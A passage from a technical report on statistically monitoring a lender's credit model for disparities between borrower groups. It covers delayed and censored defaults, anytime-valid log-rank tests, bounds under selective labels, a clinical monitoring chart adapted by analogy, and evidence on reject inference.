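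Gasparollo and Stensrud explain why adjusting for the date of the loan fails. A loan granted last month cannot have been observed at month twelve, so there is nothing to compare it with, and an assumption about such loans given their date cannot be checked against data. Any estimate for the later months is an extrapolation. They suggest asking how far the unobserved outcomes would have to differ before the conclusion changed. For the lender, suppose that 4% of group B's loans granted after the closure have defaulted by month six. Group A's twelve-month rate is 6.25%, so the gap stays within the tolerance of 2 points only if no more than 4.25% of group B's loans default in months seven to twelve. At launch, 4.7% did. Group B's new borrowers would have to do better in those months than group B's borrowers did at launch, after doing much worse in the first six, so the lender can reasonably act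 without waiting to see whether they do.

Early repayment needs separate treatment because it is a competing event, one that makes the event of interest impossible. A borrower who pays off the whole loan in month six can no longer default on it. Treating such loans as censored assumes that they would have later defaulted at the same rate as the loans that stayed open. Suppose that of 1,000 loans, 20 default in the first six months, 300 are paid off at the end of month six, and 34 of the remaining 680 default later. The share that defaulted is 5.4%, but a Kaplan–Meier curve that treats early repayment as censoring gives 6.9%.

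The correct calculation uses separate hazards for default and early repayment. For each month, the analyst multiplies the share of loans still open by the default hazard, then adds these products over the year to get the cumulative incidence of default, here 5.4%.

This matters for disparities because groups may differ in their access to refinancing. If rival banks offer better terms mainly to group A, more of group A's loans close early. Group B could then have a default rate of 6.9% against group A's 5.4%, even though an open loan carries the same risk in both groups. Comparing cumulative incidence would show this 1.5-point gap, but comparing hazards would show no disparity. Both comparisons are valid, so the lender has to specify which quantity its tolerance refers to.

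### The anytime-valid log-rank test

A survival curve describes the data at one look, and a lender that redraws it every month has the false-alarm problem again. The log-rank test, the standard way to compare event times in clinical trials, has a version that survives repeated looks. It uses only the order in which events happen. Each time a loan defaults, the analyst notes which group it belongs to. Suppose group A has y_A open loans at that moment and group B has y_B, and that an open loan in group B is θ times as likely to default as one in group A. Then

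chance that the defaulted loan is from group B = θ·y_B / (y_A + θ·y_B).

ter Schure, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2024), in *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test*, turn this into a betting game. The analyst chooses a value of θ for the null hypothesis and another that would be worth detecting. After each default, the analyst multiplies the wealth by Wald's ratio for the two values, so the false-alarm guarantee is that of the earlier betting tests. Unfinished loans take part simply by being open, so nobody has to wait for their labels.

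The test is exact no matter how unequal the groups are in size, so it suits a lender with 2.8 open loans in group A for every one in group B. The usual sequential methods for clinical trials rely on approximations and, according to ter Schure and colleagues, do not reliably control false alarms when the groups differ in size.

With the lender's tolerance of 2 points, group B's default rate can be as high as 8.25% when group A's is 6.25%, a ratio of about 1.32. After Change 2 the ratio is 1.92. The chance that the next default comes from group B is 32% at the tolerance and 41% after the change, so a default in group B multiplies the sceptic's wealth by 1.27 and one in group A multiplies it by 0.87. Any ratio below 1.32 lowers the sceptic's expected wealth, so the guarantee holds throughout the tolerance.

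The lender wants to detect a change at an unknown date, so it puts these payoffs into an e-detector. The two groups together produce 98 defaults a month at launch, or 11,760 in ten years, so the lender sets the alarm limit at 11,760 for one false alarm a decade. At the higher ratio, wealth reaches that limit after about 570 defaults, or just under five months.

When those five months start depends on whom the closure affects. People who already have loans lose their jobs too, although the delays calculated so far assume that the closure harms only loans granted afterwards. Existing borrowers' missed payments become defaults about three months later, so the alarm comes roughly eight months after the closure. This alarm comes about as early as the delinquency chart's, and it uses actual defaults and compares the groups directly. If the closure affected only new loans, older loans would dilute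 the evidence for most of the first year and the alarm would take more than a year.

The number of events needed grows quickly as the difference between the groups shrinks. *The Safe Logrank Test* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, reports how many events the conventional test needs for an 80% chance of detection with groups of equal size: 52 if one group's hazard is half the other's, 195 if it is 0.7 times, and 2,228 if it is 0.9 times. In the paper's simulations, the sequential version needed about the same number on average, or noticeably fewer, because it can stop early.

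Both versions of the paper assume a constant ratio θ when choosing what to detect. If θ varies, the false-alarm guarantee still holds, but the test loses power. In the example with different speeds, group B's early defaults would build up wealth that group A's later defaults then take away.

### Two clocks

Each default has a calendar date and a loan age, the number of months since the loan began. *Online Survival Analysis* (2026) makes the same distinction for studies in which people enter at different times, where calendar date and time since entry together determine who is at risk. This causes problems for the sequential log-rank test.

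A worked example in the *Tutorial on staggered entry* from CWI, the Dutch research institute where the test originated, shows why. Ten patients join a trial over two weeks, and the first event happens to a patient four days after joining. On that date, only two patients, one from each arm, have been in the trial for four days, so only those two are compared. Two weeks later, all ten patients have passed their fourth day. If the analyst counts time since joining, all ten now belong in the comparison, and the evidence from the first event has to be recalculated. The game is no longer fair if the value of a sceptic's past bets keeps changing, so *The Safe Logrank Test* warns that the guarantee can fail when time is counted from joining and people join at different times.

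Using the calendar clock avoids this problem, because the set of loans open on a given date never changes afterwards. But the test then treats loans in their second and eighth months as equally at risk. If the lender has recently expanded its lending to group B, that group's loans are younger, and loans cannot default in their first three months, so group B would look safer than it is.

ter Schure and colleagues point to a solution that suits the lender well. When people join in large groups, the analyst can treat each group separately. The lender compares each default only with other loans granted in the same month, so that everyone in the comparison has the same age on the same date. The payoffs from all the cohorts multiply into one running wealth. A loan that a borrower pays off early drops out of the count, and the test then compares the default risk of the loans that remain open.

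### Betting on labels as they arrive

The betting tests of the earlier sections process labels one after another, and a lender might want to use them on labels that arrive late. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, give conditions under which this works. Their application is a question-answering service that learns only later whether an answer was right. They prove that, for a fixed system whose errors are independent of one another, a betting test keeps its guarantee if a label's delay is independent of its value and the analyst processes labels in order of arrival, fixing the bet before each batch comes in. In simulations with seven different patterns of delay, the false-alarm rate was between 1.9% and 2.2%, below the permitted 5%.

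Credit violates the condition about lateness because the outcome almost completely determines the delay. The lender hears about defaults from month four onwards and about repayments in month twelve. Suppose the lender tests whether group B's default rate exceeds 8%, with a bet of 0.5. Each default multiplies wealth by 1.46 and each repayment by 0.96. Only defaults arrive during the first year, and eight of them push wealth past 20. The test therefore raises a false alarm in the fifth month after launch, even though the true rate is 7%. Smaller bets would only postpone it by a month or two.

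The lender can restore the condition by entering each loan in the test only when it reaches a fixed age, such as seven months, even if it defaulted in month four. Every label is then equally late, whatever the outcome. This is again the comparison at equal ages, so the lender cannot use the defaults it already knows about in younger cohorts unless it switches to a method, such as the log-rank test, that compares them with the loans still open.

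Widening the interval to allow for every missing label avoids any assumption about lateness. Ao and colleagues do this for human reviews that come back late. In their experiments, delays were at most 50 rounds, and the median extra wait for a decision was no more than three rounds. In the simplest case, where every loan eventually gets a label, the extra margin is the number of pending labels divided by the number of cases. This margin is too wide to be useful to the lender. Eighteen months after launch, about 4,300 of group B's 7,200 loans are pending, which adds 60 percentage points in each direction. The number of pending loans stays constant while the total grows, so the margin would shrink, but it would take about 45 years to reach 2 points.

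### Randomised comparisons with delayed outcomes

When a decision-maker assigns cases at random, analysts don't need to model whose outcomes are late or why. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) develops a method for this setting. It treats each person's possible outcomes and their dates as fixed, so the only source of chance is the random assignment to one version or the other.

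They estimate the difference in totals to date. For a lender trying out a new credit model, this is the number of defaults there would have been by today if the new model had handled every applicant, minus the number if the old one had. An unfinished loan counts as zero, which is correct for a total to date but is the error described above when estimating the twelve-month default rate. To estimate the total for one model, the analyst adds up the defaults among the applicants assigned to it and divides by the probability of assignment.

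To follow the estimate over time with an always-valid interval, the analyst would like the estimate's error to be a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything known so far, is its present value. The sceptic's wealth in a fair game is an example of a martingale. Lindon and Kallus prove that the error in the estimated difference between the two versions is in general not a martingale, whatever order the analyst receives the information in.

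An example with one applicant shows why. Suppose she would default in month five under the new model and in month nine under the old one, and a fair coin decides which model she gets. By month five, the true difference is one default. If she got the new model, the estimate counts her default twice (one divided by a half), so the error is +1. If she got the old model, the estimate is zero and the error is −1. By month nine she would have defaulted under either model, so the true difference is zero, but the estimate is +2 if she got the new model and −2 if she got the old one. An error of +1 in month five is therefore certain to become +2 in month nine, whereas in a fair game nobody could know that in advance. The change is predictable because one coin toss decides both halves of the comparison, which are observed at different times.

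The problem disappears when the analyst considers each version separately. She imagines learning the result of a borrower's coin toss at the moment when the borrower would default under that version. The error from that borrower's case is zero until then, when it changes by a random amount that averages zero. Each version's total therefore has a valid confidence sequence. Lindon and Kallus build one for each version at half the permitted error rate, then add the two margins to get a confidence sequence for the difference. The guarantee is approximate and improves as events accumulate.

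Lindon and Kallus tested the method on 500 simulated people. The treatment made outcomes arrive earlier but also made them fewer and smaller, so it led at first and the control later overtook it. Over 200 random assignments, the confidence sequence for the difference contained the true value at every moment in 99% of runs, against a target of 95%. In a real trial that compared a new software release with the old one on randomly chosen devices, the method detected an increase in crashes from memory shortage almost immediately. They rejected sequential log-rank tests for that trial because memory runs out gradually and the ratio of the two hazards does not stay constant.

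The lender can use the method directly to compare an old credit model with a new one if it randomly chooses which model handles each application. It cannot use the method to compare group A with group B, because the method needs a known probability of assignment for every person, and borrowers are not randomly assigned to a sex or an ethnic group. But it can run the randomised comparison within each group to see whether the new model changes defaults more in one group than in the other. This would not detect Change 2, because the closure of the employer raises defaults under both models alike.

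## What approved cases alone can show

The methods in the previous section handle late outcomes, but the outcomes of refused applicants never arrive. Change 1, the model fault, harms only applicants whom the lender refuses. Group B's default rate falls, so a chart for detecting rising defaults stays near zero even though the number of creditworthy people refused more than doubles.

Retraining a model on approved cases alone can move it further from the model that everyone's outcomes would produce. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with an example in which every applicant would repay. One applicant in ten is type 1 and the rest are type 2. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which ranges from zero to some maximum. It gives type 1 a score of θ and type 2 a score of −θ, and the lender approves any score of zero or more.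 If the lender could train the model on everyone's outcomes, θ would settle at zero and everyone would get a loan. But if θ starts above zero, the lender approves only type 1, all of whom repay, and retraining on their records pushes θ to its maximum. The lender keeps refusing 90% of applicants, all of them creditworthy, and has a default rate of zero.

### Bounds without assumptions

Economists call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the available kind would determine its value. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) defines Y* as a person's true outcome and Z as an indicator that equals 1 if the analyst can observe that outcome. The data contain only the product Z × Y*.

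A label of 0 is ambiguous when refused applicants are also recorded as 0. If Y* = 1 means repayment, a refused applicant has the same entry as a borrower who defaulted. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) uses 1 for default. Because a loan that was never granted cannot default, a refused applicant then has the same entry as a borrower who repaid. The lender therefore has to store the decision with each label to distinguish these cases.

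Let r be the share of a group's applicants whom the lender refuses, a the share who get a loan and repay it, and q the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. Then

share of creditworthy applicants refused = r × q / (a + r × q).

The lender's records give r and a exactly but contain no information about q, which could be anything from 0 to 1. For group B at launch, r is 0.33 and a is 0.62, so the share is between 0% (if all 200 refused applicants would default) and 35% (if all would repay). After Change 1, r is 0.67 and a is 0.32, so the share is between 0% and 68%. The true shares are 29% at launch and 63% after Change 1.

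The two ranges overlap, so approved cases alone cannot show that the share has risen. The records would be the same if the share had been 30% at launch and were 10% now. A hundred times as many loans would not narrow the ranges, because their width does not come from sampling error. Group A's range is 0 to 21%, so the records also do not show which group loses more of its creditworthy applicants.

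The lower end of the range is far-fetched, though, because it assumes that all 400 people the lender now refuses would default. The share must have risen as long as at least 104 of the 400 (26%) would repay, even if every applicant refused at launch would have repaid. The lender's own model predicts that 75% would. A weak assumption is therefore enough to establish that the harm has grown, but the lender cannot check that assumption against its own records, and the size of the increase remains very uncertain.

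Approved cases can sometimes show that a better decision rule exists, whatever the missing outcomes are. Liu and colleagues test whether the current rule could be impossible to improve under at least one possible set of missing outcomes, meaning that no other rule would be more accurate for both groups without widening the gap in approval rates. If no such set exists, they construct a single replacement that does better under every possible set. This is relevant to American employment law, under which a selection practice can be unlawful if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer's legitimate interests. However, the lender's faulty model would pass this test. If all 400 refused applicants would default, every refusal is correct, and no rule based on the same bands is more accurate for either group.

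### The scale of the problem in a real portfolio

The invented lender approves most of its applicants, whereas LendingClub, an American online lender, refused most of those in its 2012 records. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) assembled these records, keeping only loans whose final outcome was known. Of 390,644 applications, LendingClub refused 337,277 and issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 defaulted. By the same calculation as for group B, LendingClub could have refused anywhere between 0 and 88% of its creditworthy applicants.

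The refused applicants also differed from the borrowers. LendingClub required a credit score of at least 660 and issued no loans on the 180,903 applications with lower scores or the 23,097 without a recorded score. More than half of the applications therefore came from people with no comparable borrowers.

Mansouri's ranking of three default models on issued loans did not hold for all applicants. The ranking used each model's average squared error on the worst-predicted 5% of cases. On issued loans, a logistic regression that gave defaults double weight did best, with an error of 0.66 against 0.80 for each of the other two. When Mansouri estimated the error for all applicants, the same model did worst, at 0.81, and a model built from decision trees did best, at 0.73. The new ranking is uncertain because it extends the repayment pattern of borrowers to applicants whom LendingClub never accepted,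 but it is still a good reason to distrust the ranking from issued loans.

### Limiting how different the refused can be

An analyst can assume that refused applicants may differ from borrowers, but only up to a set limit. This is a stronger assumption than none at all, but weaker than assuming that the two groups behave alike. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops bounds of this kind and recommends that researchers report them, using limits that knowledge of the field can justify.

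Mansouri expresses the limit as a number Γ. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, the odds of default for those with hidden outcomes must lie between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds for those with known outcomes. If the known default rate is p, the hidden rate is then at most

Γp / (1 − p + Γp).

A Γ of 1 means the two groups default equally often. With a Γ of 2 and a known default rate of 10%, the hidden default rate is between 5% and 18%.

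In their paper on performative prediction, Valdrighi and colleagues instead limit how much the chance of repayment can differ between similar applicants. The outcomes of borrowers just above the cut-off then restrict the possible repayment rates just below it. For the lender, this could mean assuming that default rates in neighbouring bands differ by at most 20 percentage points.

The table applies these limits to group B, using only that month's records. The lender does not know the outcomes of any people with the same characteristics as its refused applicants, so the row for Γ is a rough version that compares all of the group's refused applicants with all of its borrowers.

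| Assumption about group B's refused applicants | Share of creditworthy refused at launch | Share after Change 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–35% | 0–68% |
| Odds of default within a factor of 10 of the borrowers' odds | 23–35% | 60–67% |
| Neighbouring bands differ by at most 20 points | 27–35% | 58–68% |
| True value | 29% | 63% |

Under either assumption the ranges no longer overlap, so the rise is certain if that assumption is true. If the same factor of 10 applies to group A, the gap between the groups is 3 to 21 points at launch and 39 to 54 points after Change 1. The neighbouring-band range is wider after the change because the fault removed the records of medium-band borrowers, which were the most useful for estimating the high band. The lender now has to extrapolate over two bands from the low one.

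The limit is hard to choose. Valdrighi and colleagues note that under a fixed cut-off, approved cases alone do not identify their limit, and Mansouri's limit, Γ, must come from outside the data. Setting Γ too small leads to confident errors. Mansouri tested this on the issued loans by hiding about 55% of the known outcomes in a way that made the true Γ equal to 3. With Γ set to 1, the method ranked the models in all 120 comparisons and got 16 wrong. With Γ set to 3 and the worst 5% of cases as the measure, it ranked the models correctly in 37 of 60 comparisons and gave no ranking in the other 23. With the worst 10% as the measure, it could not rank the models in any comparison.

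A medical study gives reason for caution about small values of Γ. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from a heart tracing which patients would need a stent or bypass. Doctors learn this only for patients they send for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test. The models were scored by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They scored 0.74 to 0.77 among catheterised patients, but 0.38 to 0.48 at predicting serious heart events within 30 days among untested patients.

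Schubert and colleagues explain the reversal by how doctors choose whom to test. A patient with a normal tracing gets the invasive test only if something else is worrying, such as symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal tracing is therefore associated with disease that it cannot show, and the models learn to treat it as a bad sign. The comparison with untested patients is imperfect because it uses a different outcome for them. But the same thing could happen at a bank whose staff approve weak applications only when they have reassuring information that the model lacks.

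### Bounds from a predictor's confidence

In their work on long-term fairness, Valdrighi and colleagues let a model guess the missing outcomes (the subject of the next section) and work out how wrong the resulting disparity can be. For the gap between two groups in the share of creditworthy applicants, they prove that

estimated gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀),

where r is a group's refusal rate and ε is the average error of the guesses for its refused applicants. After Change 1, the lender's scores imply that 300 of group B's 400 refused applicants would repay, when 330 would. The error is −7.5 points, the refusal rate is two-thirds, and the estimated share of creditworthy people in group B is 5 points too low (82% instead of 87%).

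The true gap is within the tolerance if the estimated gap is at most half the tolerance and the error term is at most the other half. Equality of opportunity has a more complicated formula and stricter conditions, but the principle is the same. Since nobody observes the error term, Valdrighi and colleagues bound it by checking the guesses on approved cases, giving more weight to those that resemble refused ones. The bound gets looser as approved and refused applicants become less alike.

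The method gives no bound if some kind of applicant never gets a loan, as with the invented lender, which approves nobody in the high band. The paper's algorithm avoids this by approving some risky applicants on purpose. In a simulated lending market with a tolerance of 0.05, it kept the gap in equality of opportunity within the tolerance, though it earned less than the four methods it was compared with. Those methods had no access to refused applicants' outcomes and ended with gaps of 0.30 to 0.41.

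### Monitoring patients whose treatment changes the outcome

All the approaches so far try to measure how large a disparity is, but a monitor may only need to detect a change. The most useful work on detecting change comes from hospitals. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) study models that predict a harmful event, such as septic shock. When the model rates a patient as high risk, doctors are more likely to treat the patient, and the treatment may prevent the event, so a correct prediction looks like a false alarm. Feng and colleagues therefore monitor only the patients who received standard care and no extra treatment, because the model has not altered their outcomes.

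Untreated patients mostly have low predicted risk, and the mix changes as the model changes and as doctors learn to trust it. The overall error rate among them can therefore change even when the model is as good as before. Weighting each patient based on their chance of going untreated could correct for the mix, but nobody knows these chances exactly, and very small ones make the weights unstable.

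Feng and colleagues monitor calibration instead, because a change in how many patients have a given prediction does not affect how often the event follows that prediction. They prove that an ordinary monitor of calibration among untreated patients keeps its false-alarm rate if either of two conditions holds:

- Conditional exchangeability: among patients with the same prediction, the doctor's decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment.
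- Constant selection bias: untreated patients may differ from all patients with the same prediction, but the difference in their risk stays the same over time.

The weaker requirement is that selection bias stays constant. Suppose that 10% of all patients with a certain prediction would have the event without treatment, but only 6% of the untreated ones do, because doctors notice signs that the model lacks. The monitor then underestimates the rate by 4 points. If the rate among the untreated later rises to 11% and the difference is still 4 points, the rate for all patients has risen to 15%. Both rates have risen by 5 points, so the monitor measures the change correctly.

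This works only for differences in risk. In this example, the odds rise by a factor of 1.9 among untreated patients but 1.6 among all patients, so a monitor that measures changes in odds would misstate the size of the change. Both conditions also require that, given the prediction, a patient's outcome is unrelated to earlier data. If the hospital retrains the model, it has to use different patients for retraining and monitoring.

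### The score-based chart

Unlike the CUSUM charts described earlier, Feng and colleagues' chart doesn't need the rate before the change or a size of change to look for. For each untreated patient, it subtracts the risk the patient would have if nothing had changed from the outcome (1 or 0), then multiplies the result by the model's prediction and any other variables in use. This product, called the score, averages zero until a change occurs. Like Page's chart, it reports the largest total over all possible starting points, but it ignores the total's sign, so it can detect a rise or a fall.

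A hospital rarely knows the exact risks before a change. The chart estimates them for each patient from earlier patients only, which keeps the average score near zero. It then needs an alarm limit that allows for this uncertainty and for a changing mix of patients, which Feng and colleagues call a dynamic control limit:

1. Collect outcomes for an initial run of untreated patients during a period without a change, and fit a curve that links predictions to outcomes.
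2. When the next untreated patient's outcome arrives, update the chart.
3. Simulate an outcome for the same patient in many imaginary histories in which nothing has changed, and update a chart for each history.
4. Set the limit so that the share of imaginary charts above it equals the part of the false-alarm risk allotted to this moment. Discard those charts and continue.

The allotment is an alpha-spending function like those used in vaccine surveillance. The imaginary charts contain the same patients as the real one, so if the hospital suddenly treats most high-risk patients, the limit moves with the chart. The guarantee is approximate and covers a monitoring period of fixed length. In simulations with a 10% target, the false alarm rate was too high when the initial run was short and fell to the target as the run grew longer.

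### Simulations and a test on surgical nausea

Feng and colleagues also simulated a change in risk in the middle of monitoring to test how retraining and doctors' trust affect detection. When the change was large, continual retraining delayed the typical alarm by 80 observations. When it was small, the chart raised an alarm in fewer than half of the runs, because retraining often repaired the model first. The chart was less reliable when the model was poorly calibrated. In simulations where conditions never changed, it raised alarms in 19% of runs for one type of retrained model.

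The simulation most relevant to lending varied how closely doctors followed the model. In the most extreme case, they treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. Following the model this closely made little difference to the time until an alarm when the change affected low-risk and high-risk patients alike. When the change affected mainly high-risk patients, the alarm came much later, because the hospital had treated most of the patients who would have revealed it. Detection also depended on selection bias staying constant. If doctors began to rely more on their own information just as the model deteriorated, the chance of detection dropped by 30%.

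Feng and colleagues then tested the chart on past records of 2,434 surgical patients at a San Francisco hospital, using a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after an operation. They counted patients as treated if they received at least two anti-nausea drugs. They trained the model on data from January 2018 to May 2019, used the next 200 patients as the initial run, and began monitoring in mid-December 2019 with a permitted false-alarm risk of 20%. The chart started to rise in May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and raised an alarm late that year. In a second test that began in October 2020, they retrained the model after every ten observations, using 40% of the data for retraining and 60% for monitoring. The chart raised no alarm in that test.

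It is hard to tell whether the alarm was correct. Feng and colleagues assumed conditional exchangeability and did not test it. Their list of possible causes includes a change in how the anaesthesia department gave anti-nausea drugs. If doctors were choosing patients for those drugs by signs the model did not have, a new drug policy alone could have changed the nausea rate among untreated patients and set off the alarm.

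### What carries over to lending

Feng and colleagues do not discuss lending or disparities between groups, so what follows is an analogy. An approved applicant is like an untreated patient, because in both cases the outcome shows what the model tried to predict, and a refused applicant is like a treated patient. The lender would run one chart for each group and check whether borrowers in each band default at the predicted rate. Feng and colleagues assume that outcomes are known immediately, so the lender would also have to enter each loan at a fixed age, as in the previous section.

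Such a chart can detect Change 2, the employer's closure, as the risk-adjusted CUSUM does. The condition for its false-alarm guarantee, conditional exchangeability, is also easy to satisfy. It means that, among applicants with the same score, the decision gives no further information about who would repay. This holds when a fixed cut-off decides every case, because the decision then depends only on the score.

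Feng and colleagues point out that detecting a change requires overlap, although controlling false alarms does not. Doctors provide some overlap by leaving at least a few high-risk patients untreated, whereas a lender with a fixed cut-off approves nobody beyond it. If a debt-relief scheme cut the default rate of group B's high-band applicants from 25% to 5%, the lender would refuse 190 of group B's creditworthy applicants a month instead of 150, or 34% instead of 29%. No chart of approved loans would show the change.

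If the lender's staff can overrule the model, the guarantee holds only if the selection bias stays constant. Suppose loan officers interview group B's 200 medium-band applicants and refuse 40 with unstable jobs, 10 of whom would default. Of the 160 who get loans, another 10 default. The true default rate in the band is 10%, but the rate among borrowers is 6.25%. If the lender then abolished the interviews, the rate among borrowers would rise to 10%, and the chart would eventually signal a deterioration although no applicant had become riskier. The chart could also miss a real deterioration, which is worse. Suppose instead that the employer closed, doubling the band's true default rate to 20%, and the officers responded by refusing the 100 riskiest applicants, 34 of whom would have defaulted. Only 6 of the 100 borrowers would default, and the chart would show no change.

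Change 1 is a change in approval policy. Group B's applicants would default at 13% both before and after it, but the rate among those approved falls from 7% to 4%. The selection bias for the group as a whole therefore grows from 6 points to 9, and a monitor that assumed it was constant would wrongly show that group B had become safer. A chart that conditions on the bands avoids this mistake, but it raises no alarm because it has no new medium-band loans in group B.

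For cases like this, where treatment decisions hide the patients whose risk has changed, Feng and colleagues suggest adding other data sources or withholding the model's recommendation from some patients at random.

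## Reject inference and the evidence on it

Lenders have long been able to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid instead of collecting more data on them. This is called reject inference, and lenders usually do it so that they can train their next credit model on everyone who applied. A monitor could use the same results to estimate the share of creditworthy applicants the lender refused.

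The methods differ in what they assume about why outcomes are missing. Outcomes are missing at random if, among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, approval is unrelated to who would repay, and missing not at random otherwise. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the second case, in which staff overrule a good score because of a court judgment that the model does not include. If a lender always follows its scorecard and keeps all the data behind it, outcomes are missing at random.

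### Methods that assume outcomes are missing at random

Extrapolation is the simplest method. The analyst fits a default model to the borrowers and uses it to predict each refused applicant's probability of default. In a common version, the analyst then labels refused applicants above some cut-off as defaulters and the rest as repayers, and fits a new model to all applicants.

Reweighting produces no labels, only a weight for each borrower. Crook and Banasik (2002), in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, describe the usual procedure. The analyst models the chance of approval, sorts all applicants into bands by that chance, and counts the approved (A) and refused (R) in each band. Every borrower in the band then gets the weight

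(A + R) / A.

If a band has 100 borrowers and 50 refused applicants, each borrower counts one and a half times. This assumes that the refused applicants would have repaid at the same rate as the borrowers in their band, and it requires some borrowers in every band. The invented lender approves nobody in the high band, so A is zero there and the weight is undefined.

Self-training repeats extrapolation in small steps. The analyst labels only the refused applicants about whom the model is most confident, adds them to the training data, refits the model and repeats. A wrong label in one round becomes training data for the next. Kozodoi and colleagues try to limit these errors with a version called bias-aware self-learning. It drops the refused applicants who least resemble borrowers (and those who resemble them most, since they add little), assigns labels with a simple model, trains a more powerful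 model for the final scores, and adds more defaulters than repayers. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, likewise label only the refused applicants closest to the borrowers. These restrictions make the extrapolation more plausible, but they leave the other refused applicants without labels.

### Methods that allow for hidden reasons

Parcelling groups refused applicants by score range and assigns defaults in each range at an assumed rate. If borrowers in a range default at 10%, the analyst might assume 15% for refused applicants and label that share of them as defaulters at random. This accounts for hidden reasons behind refusals if the five-point increase is correct. The analyst sets the increase by judgement, and *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) points out that nobody can then test whether the model is appropriate.

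James Heckman's selection model of 1979 tries to estimate the hidden part. In its form for yes/no outcomes it has two equations:

approved if a × (application data) + u > 0,

defaults if b × (application data) + v > 0,

where u and v stand for influences that the data do not record. The model takes in every applicant's data and decision and the borrowers' outcomes, and it gives a default model together with the correlation between u and v. Suppose that people who got a loan despite a weak application default less often than their data suggest. Whoever approved them probably knew something good about them, so the model infers that refused applicants are riskier than they look. It assumes that u and v follow a joint normal distribution. The estimate is much more trustworthy if the analyst also has an exclusion variable, which affects the decision but not repayment, such as which of two differently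 strict loan officers happened to take the case.

A shadow variable is the mirror image of an exclusion variable. It predicts repayment, but among people with the same eventual outcome and the same other data it has no bearing on the decision. Suppose that 60% of borrowers who repay have lived at their address for over five years, compared with 20% of borrowers who default. If length of residence is a valid shadow variable, the same percentages hold among refused applicants. If 50% of the refused turn out to be long-term residents, the share q who would have repaid must satisfy

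0.6q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.5,

so q is 75%. The lender has learned how the refused would have behaved without lending to any of them. But this depends on the variable being a strong predictor. If the two percentages were 60% and 58%, an error of one point in the share of long-term residents among the refused would move q by 50 points.

### Hand and Henley's objection

In 1993 the statisticians Hand and Henley asked, in the title of a paper, whether reject inference can ever work. Crook and Banasik set out their argument. For applicants with recorded characteristics x,

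P(default | x) = P(default | x, approved) × P(approved | x) + P(default | x, refused) × P(refused | x).

The lender's records contain every quantity on the right-hand side except the default rate of refused applicants. Extrapolation and reweighting both set it equal to the borrowers' rate. This is correct if x includes every characteristic the old decision used. If the old decision also used something that affects repayment but is missing from x, the estimate is biased.

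The bias can be large, as in the earlier example where loan officers refuse 40 medium-band applicants with unstable jobs. If the records omit job stability, extrapolation gives these applicants the borrowers' default rate of 6.25%, when their true rate is 25%.

Extrapolation adds no information even if its assumption holds. A well-specified logistic regression fitted to the borrowers then already gives the right probabilities, and the labels it assigns to refused applicants add nothing to that fit. Crook and Banasik note that the coefficients hardly change but their standard errors come out too small, because the analyst has counted inferred labels as observed outcomes.

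The strongest reply is that a lender can also use credit bureau records, which show how some refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. According to Crook and Banasik, Ash and Meester used such records for business leases, and at every approval rate the predicted share of bad leases was considerably closer to the true share than with a model of approved cases alone. Hand and Henley's argument does not apply here, because the records provide data on the missing term. A valid exclusion variable or shadow variable also adds information, namely a fact about how the lender made its decisions.

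*Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes buying bureau data on refused applicants as unrealistic for some lenders. The data also cover only people who found credit elsewhere, possibly on worse terms. If group B's refused applicants find other loans less often than group A's, the reject inference estimate will be weakest for group B, the group the lender is most worried about.

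### Tests with real outcomes

Practitioners disagree about whether reject inference is worth doing. *Reject Inference* (2025) reports that some attribute any benefit to chance, while others find moderate gains. Settling the question requires outcomes for people a lender would normally refuse, and two research groups have had such data.

Crook and Banasik studied 12,208 people who applied for a British credit product in 1997. The provider had given credit to virtually all of them to learn about the whole population, and it recorded which applicants its scorecard would have refused, about a third. An account was bad if it went to debt recovery within twelve months. They trained one model on the applicants the scorecard would have accepted and another on everyone, then tested both on 4,069 applicants not used for training. The AUROC (the measure of ranking ability used in the heart-tracing study)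 was 0.7818 for the first model and 0.7837 for the second. Even knowing the true outcomes of the applicants the scorecard would have refused therefore raised the AUROC by only 0.002. Reweighting lowered the AUROC to 0.7765.

Crook and Banasik then simulated stricter lenders. A model trained on only the safest fifth of applicants scored 0.782, against 0.805 for one trained on everyone, so there was more to gain from reject inference. Reweighting lowered the score to 0.737. Extrapolation classified 69.8% of applicants correctly, compared with 70.2% with no correction, and they call it "both useless and harmless". Knowing the share of bad payers among all applicants did help, raising the figure to 72.6% by letting them set a better cut-off. A model trained on everyone reached 73.7%.

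The error in evaluating the models was far larger than the error in building them. The strict lender's model appeared to classify 89% of applicants correctly when tested on those the lender had accepted, but the true figure was 70%.

Kozodoi and colleagues ran the more demanding test, with 2,409 recorded features instead of 46. Their data came from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain, and included 39,579 accepted applicants, 18,047 refused applicants and 1,967 whom Monedo approved at random. The bad rate (the share at least three months behind on payments) was 39% among the accepted applicants and 66% in the random sample. The table shows how models performed on the random sample after different corrections. The last column is the average bad rate among approved applicants at approval rates between 20% and 40%.

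| Treatment of refused applicants | AUROC | Bad rate among the approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all of them bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label them by bureau score | 0.798 | 25.1% |
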